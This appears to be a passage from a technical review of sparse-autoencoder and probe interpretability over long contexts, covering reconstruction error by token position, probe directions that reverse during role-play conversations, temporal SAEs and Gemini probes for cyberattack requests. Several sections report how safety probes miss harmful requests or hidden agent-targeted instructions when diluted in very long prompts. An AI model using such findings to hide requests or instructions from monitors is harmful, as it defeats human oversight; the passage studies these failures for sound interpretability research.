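In the Pythia and Qwen models, tokens other than the first evidently have massive activations too. For the Pythia-160M SAE, the total error without the first token still rose from 4.0% at 128 tokens to 8.6% at 512. It is safer to report the error outside the dominant direction, or to scale all vectors to the same length before measuring, as Gao and colleagues do.

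Massive activations don't account for the results of the GPT-2 stress test. The test measured each position separately and left out the first token, which in GPT-2 removes the dominant direction almost completely. The loss, which doesn't depend on the norm of the vectors, also rose.

The distortion varies between published dictionaries. Delisle and Tan compared the total error with the error outside the dominant direction for several suites. The two typically differed by 2% to 5% for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, but for McDougall and colleagues' Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction was about twice the total.

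*Qwen-Scope* is a special case because its developers removed vectors with extremely large norms from the training data. One of its SAEs for Qwen3-8B had a total error of 102% on all tokens. When Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms, the error fell to 24%. They left out about one token per 128-token window, so most were probably the first tokens in their windows. A user who ran this SAE on every token could easily conclude that it doesn't work.

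### Why the first token still matters

In a million-token prompt, the first token has almost no effect on the average error, but many later heads use it as an attention sink, so reconstructing it badly can still harm predictions throughout the prompt. Gao and colleagues found that replacing the first token's vector with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions much more than replacing other tokens' vectors, even though the first token's relative reconstruction error was lower.

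Delisle and Tan tested how much models depend on the dominant direction. When they set the value along this direction to its overall average at every token of their test texts, the loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used the average for each position instead, the loss stayed at 2.60. In this model, the value at each position is therefore nearly constant from text to text, and a program can keep the original value and use the SAE for the rest of the vector.

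One recommended method removes the dominant direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the output. This reduced the error in the other directions by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models. One reason is that an ordinary SAE uses nearly all its active features on the dominant direction when it processes a massive activation, about 63 of the 64 available in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

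Massive activations can also mislead researchers about which features matter. Delisle and Tan switched off the features of a GPT-2 SAE one at a time and ranked them by the rise in loss. Of the top 50, 47 had no close match in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point and the order of its training data, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In a separate experiment with ten GPT-2 SAEs, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 5.5% to 70% when the ranking ignored the loss at the first position.

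Circuit discovery also picks out the features with the largest effects, so some of its top-ranked features may be accidents of training that help to rebuild an attention sink. A researcher can check for this by leaving out features whose directions are close to the dominant direction. In Delisle and Tan's tests, this removed at most 4% of the features and needed no retraining.

### Training windows and context limits

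Newer dictionaries cover larger models, but their training windows have not grown as much as the models' context limits. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, trains on windows of 512 tokens for Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. For the two Gemma suites and *Qwen-Scope*, the table lists the length of the texts used in published tests, which may differ from the training length. The last column is the model's context limit divided by the window length.

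| Dictionaries | Model | Window length | Model's context limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs in the 2024 stress test | GPT-2 small | 128 (training) | 1,024 | 8 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 64 (training) | 1,024 | 16 |
| Marks's dictionary | Pythia-70M | up to 128 (training) | 2,048 | 16 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 (training) | 131,072 | 128 |
| *ScopeSAE* | Llama-3.1-8B | 512 (training) | 131,072 | 256 |
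| Delisle and Tan | Llama-3.1-8B | 128 (training) | 131,072 | 1,024 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 1,024 (tests) | 8,192 | 8 |
| McDougall and colleagues, Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 27B | 1,024 (tests) | 131,072 | 128 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-8B | 128 (tests) | 32,768 | 256 |

GPT-2's dictionaries failed to reconstruct activations accurately within a context only eight times as long as their training windows. Llama-3.1-8B's context is at least 128 times as long as its dictionaries' training windows. Rotary encoding may make this larger difference harmless, but the results from Pythia, which also uses rotary encoding, cover only about 2,000 tokens.

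A longer training window wouldn't necessarily give a dictionary many late positions to learn from. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes training SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Most web pages end long before 32,000 tokens, and *Recursive Sparse Attention* notes that suitable documents become scarcer as the target length increases. Joining short pages would fill the window, but the late tokens would mostly depend on recent text, as in the Pythia test.

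Published measurements of reconstruction error by position above 32,000 tokens are hard to find and may not exist. The tests above used windows of at most 2,049 tokens. Anthropic tested turn-averaged SAEs on documents of about 30,000 tokens, but compared descriptions of the documents rather than errors at each position.

The shorter tests may not predict what happens at such lengths, even in a model with rotary encoding. Suppose an attention head spreads its weight evenly over n earlier tokens. As with the averaged spans in the previous section, independent variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens would make that part of the signal ten times weaker. Features that depend on it could fall below their activation thresholds, which would increase the error even if the residual stream contained no new directions. Heads that attend mainly to nearby tokens would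 be much less affected, so the error might rise only in some layers.

Computing time is not a good reason to leave this untested. With the example model and the larger Llama Scope dictionaries, measuring the error in every layer for 100 documents would take about 25 minutes on an H100 at 100,000 tokens per document, or 17 hours at a million. Each bin of 1,000 positions would average over 100,000 vectors, as many as the GPT-2 stress test used in total. Measuring the rise in loss takes a separate run for each layer, so 100 documents would take about 8 hours at 100,000 tokens and about 500 hours at a million.

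## Whether a feature keeps its meaning late in a text

Low reconstruction error at late positions would not prove that the features there still match their labels, because the error is calculated without the labels. Suppose a model writes along one direction whenever a statement is true, but after 50,000 tokens of role play it writes along the same direction whenever a statement suits its character. The dictionary would reconstruct both vectors equally well, but the label "true statement" would be wrong for the later one. A feature could also keep responding to the same kind of text while its effect on the output changes.

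Good reconstruction and meaningful features don't always go together on short texts either. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) study feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one's role. For example, a feature for words starting with S may end up covering only the short ones. When they trained an SAE for Pythia-160M on texts with 30% of the tokens replaced by dots, its score for avoiding absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5, but the variance it explained fell from 72.2% to 71.3%.

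### Directions that reverse during a conversation

The best evidence that meanings can change comes from single directions, not dictionaries. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each with both possible answers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, to distinguish factual answers from false ones. For new questions, they calculated

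margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the false one. A negative margin means that the probe has the answers the wrong way round.

A probe trained only on bare questions reversed within three short exchanges when the user announced that it was "opposite day". Because the probe might have detected only which answer the model was supposed to give, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data. The new probe still reversed in other conversations, including one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it praises the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe kept working on general science questions, but its margin became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras also fell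 from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

Length alone doesn't explain these reversals. In a scripted debate, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations follow the role the model is playing. If so, interpreting them is riskier in a long chat than in a long novel.

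The direction may always have meant something like "what this speaker would assert" rather than "factual". The two meanings are nearly the same in a short, sober exchange and separate only later, so labels based on short texts can't distinguish between them.

The effect of a direction can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found one, at the token before the answer, that made "yes" more likely when they strengthened it. Strengthening it made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation but still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, so an intervention that works in one long context may fail in another. They tested only a few conversations. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4B version, so results from small models may understate the problem.

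### Words that take on new roles

A prompt can also give familiar words a new role. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid or ring, and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The prompts never showed the layout, but the model's vectors for the words came to reflect it. In one ring, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 and on nearly opposite sides by layer 26.

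To track the change, they measured

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours in the layout and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbouring words have similar vectors. E reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved rapidly, so the reorganization was fairly sudden. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a theory of this effect, in which the vectors converge both as the context gets longer and from layer to layer.

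The old meaning doesn't always disappear. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a new order, the usual weekly circle remained in the two directions with the most variation, and the new order appeared in the next two. A "Monday" feature could therefore still be correct but miss the role "Monday" has in the prompt, and that role may determine the output.

### Statistics that change with position

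These experiments use unusual prompts, but ordinary text also changes the model's vectors as it accumulates. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this conflicts with how SAEs learn. The training loss is a sum over tokens, and no term connects one position to another. In Bayesian terms, the SAE assumes that

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Π exp(−λR(zₜ)),

where zₜ is the list of feature activations at position t, R is the penalty on active features and λ is its strength. The activations at different positions are then independent, and the number of active features follows the same distribution everywhere.

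Lubana and colleagues tested this assumption on activations from two language models. At each position, they estimated the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the activation vectors vary between texts. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly flat in artificial data with constant statistics. The correlations between a vector and earlier ones also depended on position. The vectors of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance at the current token.

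The 80% figure shows a strong dependence on recent text. In a model such as Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries, 500 random vectors would account for only about 22% of another random vector. But the test can't measure anything at 100,000 tokens, because 2,304 independent earlier vectors would always account for 100%.

The rising dimension matters because an SAE can usually use only a limited number of features per token. Suppose the vectors near some point can vary in 60 independent ways and the SAE uses 50 features. No fixed set of 50 features can cover all 60, so an SAE with low error has to switch features as the vector moves. Lubana and colleagues prove that two very similar vectors can then have different sets of active features. If the dimension keeps rising in long prompts, this switching could become more common without any increase in error.

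An SAE that treats tokens separately can learn features that last, because the vectors themselves carry context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a feature of a standard SAE activates, later vectors continue to point slightly more in its direction. In natural documents they could still detect this effect 512 tokens later, the longest gap they tested. But adding the previous token's activations to the reconstruction removed less than 1% of the error. So, at least for reconstruction, treating tokens separately seems to do little harm on short texts.

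### Dictionaries that use earlier tokens

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each vector into a part that an attention layer can predict from earlier tokens and a new part that a sparse dictionary encodes. On web text, its error matched that of the best standard SAE, 0.139. In stories, the predictable part grouped tokens by event, while standard SAEs tended to group them by word, for example putting occurrences of "and" together.

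This design has several drawbacks. The predictable part isn't sparse, so it doesn't provide a short list of features to read. Training was sometimes unstable on Llama, and in a late layer the predictable part was no longer dominant. Luo and colleagues trained the design on 500 million tokens, half as many as Lubana and colleagues had used. Their version explained 62% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 73% for a standard SAE. The attention layer is large, with about 1.07 billion parameters, and it works on 16,384 numbers per token, four times the width of the example model. For each pair of tokens, it therefore needs about four times as much computation as one of that model's attention layers.

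Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the usual encoder and decoder but change the training. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and add a loss term that favours making these features similar on neighbouring tokens and different between texts. The resulting features identified a passage's subject better than those of standard SAEs, with almost no drop in reconstruction quality.

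However, it isn't clear that meaningful features should vary smoothly. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) point out in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that conceptual features often activate at scattered positions. The smoothness may also be hard to reproduce. In Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues found that the high-level features changed less abruptly than the others, but Luo and colleagues found the opposite when they trained their own version.

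Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. Some features remained active in later, unrelated passages. The encoder has no memory, so the model's vectors must have caused this, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model was retaining earlier context. A feature labelled as scientific could therefore be active in a passage that isn't about science because an earlier part of the prompt was.

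Persistent SAEs let training determine how long each feature lasts. Feature j has a state hⱼ that combines its previous state with its new activation aⱼ:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t).

The decoder uses these states to reconstruct the vector. A feature with λⱼ near 0 is an ordinary one that depends on the current token, and a feature with λⱼ near 1 fades slowly. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's input, probes on standard features detected the instructions well at the end of the passage, but their performance fell towards chance within 350 tokens. The slowest 1% of the persistent features kept more of the signal.

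Luo and colleagues varied the training length from 32 to 512 tokens in Pythia-160M. With windows of 32 tokens, the median λ was 0.122 and the 95th percentile was 0.394. With windows of 512 tokens, they were 0.151 and 0.502. They consider the learned timescales stable, but this is weak evidence about prompts of 100,000 tokens. With a λ of 0.502, half of the state is gone after one token, so even most of the slower features retain information only very briefly. Training on windows of 512 tokens also doesn't reward preserving anything for longer than that.

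The design also limits how long an activation can affect the state. Luo and colleagues cap λ at 0.999, which gives a half-life of at most 693 tokens. After 100,000 tokens, an activation contributes less than one part in 10⁴³ of its original amount. Even if the timescales stayed the same on long texts, the feature could still respond to different content.

### Probes on million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on far longer inputs in their Gemini study. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and also used short prompts to choose the alarm thresholds. For the long tests, they surrounded harmful and harmless requests with code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

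| How the probe combines token scores | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

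Averaging over the whole prompt again dilutes a short request, and the probe that takes the maximum token score gives false alarms on unrelated code. Training on long prompts solved both problems but was 22 times as expensive. Averaging over 10 tokens at a time worked nearly as well without any long training prompts.

That last result is encouraging for long-context interpretability. A probe trained only on short prompts still detected attack requests among nearly a million tokens, so the model must have represented them similarly in both cases. The large failures came mostly from how the probes combined positions. But this is one concept in one model, and unlike the role play in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the surrounding code gave no reason to interpret the request differently.

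### From probes to features

A probe and an SAE feature both read a vector along a direction, so findings about one are relevant to the other. But a probe's direction usually overlaps with many features. If w is the probe's direction, its score is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ zᵢ (w · dᵢ),

plus a constant, where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its decoder direction.

The score can therefore reverse even if every feature keeps its meaning. Suppose a factual answer activates an "established fact" feature at 2, and a false answer that suits the role activates an "in character" feature at 3. If w · d is 1 for the fact feature and 0.9 for the other, the factual answer scores 2 and the false one 2.7, so the probe ranks the false answer higher even though both feature labels are correct. Lampinen and colleagues recommend checking SAE features, and the reversals they found are a good reason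 to do so, but those reversals don't show that any particular feature changed its meaning.

A reliable probe doesn't guarantee reliable features either. Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that probes on SAE features did worse than probes on the model's raw vectors across eight datasets that differed from the training data. Training on texts with dots raised the SAE probes' scores by 1.5 points in Pythia-160M and 2.4 in Gemma 2 2B, which closed only part of the gap. The Gemini probes might therefore have failed on long prompts if they had used SAE features instead of raw vectors.

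### False alarms add up

Even a feature whose meaning never changes becomes less trustworthy in a longer prompt. If it activates wrongly with probability p at each token, and errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in T tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ ≈ 1 − e^(−pT).

If a feature fires wrongly on one token in 100,000, independently of other tokens, the chance of at least one false activation is 1% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 63% in one of 100,000. If one prompt in 1,000 contains what the feature should detect, a researcher who checks 1,000 prompts of 100,000 tokens will get about 630 false alarms and at most one correct detection.

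Clustered errors do less damage. If wrong activations come in runs of ten, the probability of at least one in 100,000 tokens falls to about 10%. In practice, the false alarm rate of the maximum probe for Gemini rose from 1.1% on short prompts to 82.1% on long ones, as one would expect if each long prompt contained about 150 independent short ones. For prompts of 900,000 tokens, each short one would be about 6,000 tokens long. If the actual short prompts were shorter, assuming independence overstates the problem.

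Raising the activation threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Suppose a feature's input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 on irrelevant tokens and 6 on the token that matters. The table shows what happens if the researcher accepts false alarms in 1% of prompts.

| Prompt length | False alarms with the threshold at 4.26 | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Real cases missed at that threshold |
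|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.26 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 5.20 | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 5.61 | 35% |

Real activations probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the actual problem could be worse. A small change in the model's vectors would also matter. If the mean activation on irrelevant tokens rose from 0 to 0.5 at late positions, wrong activations would become about eight times as common at the original threshold.

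To be 95% confident that a feature is reliable enough for prompts of 100,000 tokens, a researcher would need to test it on about 30 million irrelevant tokens without finding an error. That is 300 documents of this length, which the example model could process in 42 minutes on an H100. Checking that none of the documents contains a real case of what the feature represents would take much longer.

Wrongly active features are less of a problem for attribution graphs than for simple searches, because a feature in a graph must also have some influence on the output to matter. But a researcher who picks one interesting feature from a graph with millions of nodes has many chances to pick a misleading one.

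### The same passage early and late

The most direct test is to put the same passage near the start and near the end of a long prompt and compare its features. A researcher could insert each of 100 passages, about 150 tokens long, after 1,000 tokens of other text and again after 99,000. A question about the passage would immediately follow it, to keep the distance between passage and answer the same.

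For each token of the passage, the researcher would compare which features are active, and how strongly, when the passage appears early in the text and when it appears late. To check the feature descriptions, a judge who doesn't know the passage's position would use them to predict where each feature is active. If the predictions are good for the early position but poor for the late one, the descriptions no longer fit late in the text. The researcher would also suppress the same features by the same amount at both positions, let the model recompute its attention each time, and compare how the answer changes.

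Some differences would be legitimate, since "The bank closed early" should produce different features after a text about rivers than after one about money. If a model's only position encoding is rotary, moving the whole prompt to higher position numbers changes nothing, so any difference between early and late must come from the text before the passage. The test therefore has to separate the effect of that text's length from the effect of its subject.

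| Comparison | What a large difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Early and late, after unrelated text | The amount of earlier text affects the features |
| Two different unrelated texts, same position | Features normally vary this much with context |
| Role play and a story on the same subject | The test can detect a real change in meaning |
| The model's vectors, early and late | The model has changed, not only the dictionary's description of it |

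The difference between early and late positions should count as evidence of a length problem only if it is clearly bigger than the difference between two unrelated texts at the same position. If the model's vectors hardly differ but the active features do, the dictionary is probably switching features in the way Lubana and colleagues describe. If the vectors differ too, the researcher can check whether the model answers the same question differently at the two positions. If it does, it may have reinterpreted the passage.

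The test needs only modest compute because the program can process each long text once and reuse its key-value cache. With 20 different texts, 100 passages and 50 interventions per passage, the late half of the test would take about 50 minutes on an H100 for the example model at 100,000 tokens, or about 9 hours at a million.

The Gemini experiments come close to this design. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests at the start of a long prompt, at the end, or just before the last block of code. But they tested probes rather than SAE features, and their main results combine the three placements into one error rate.
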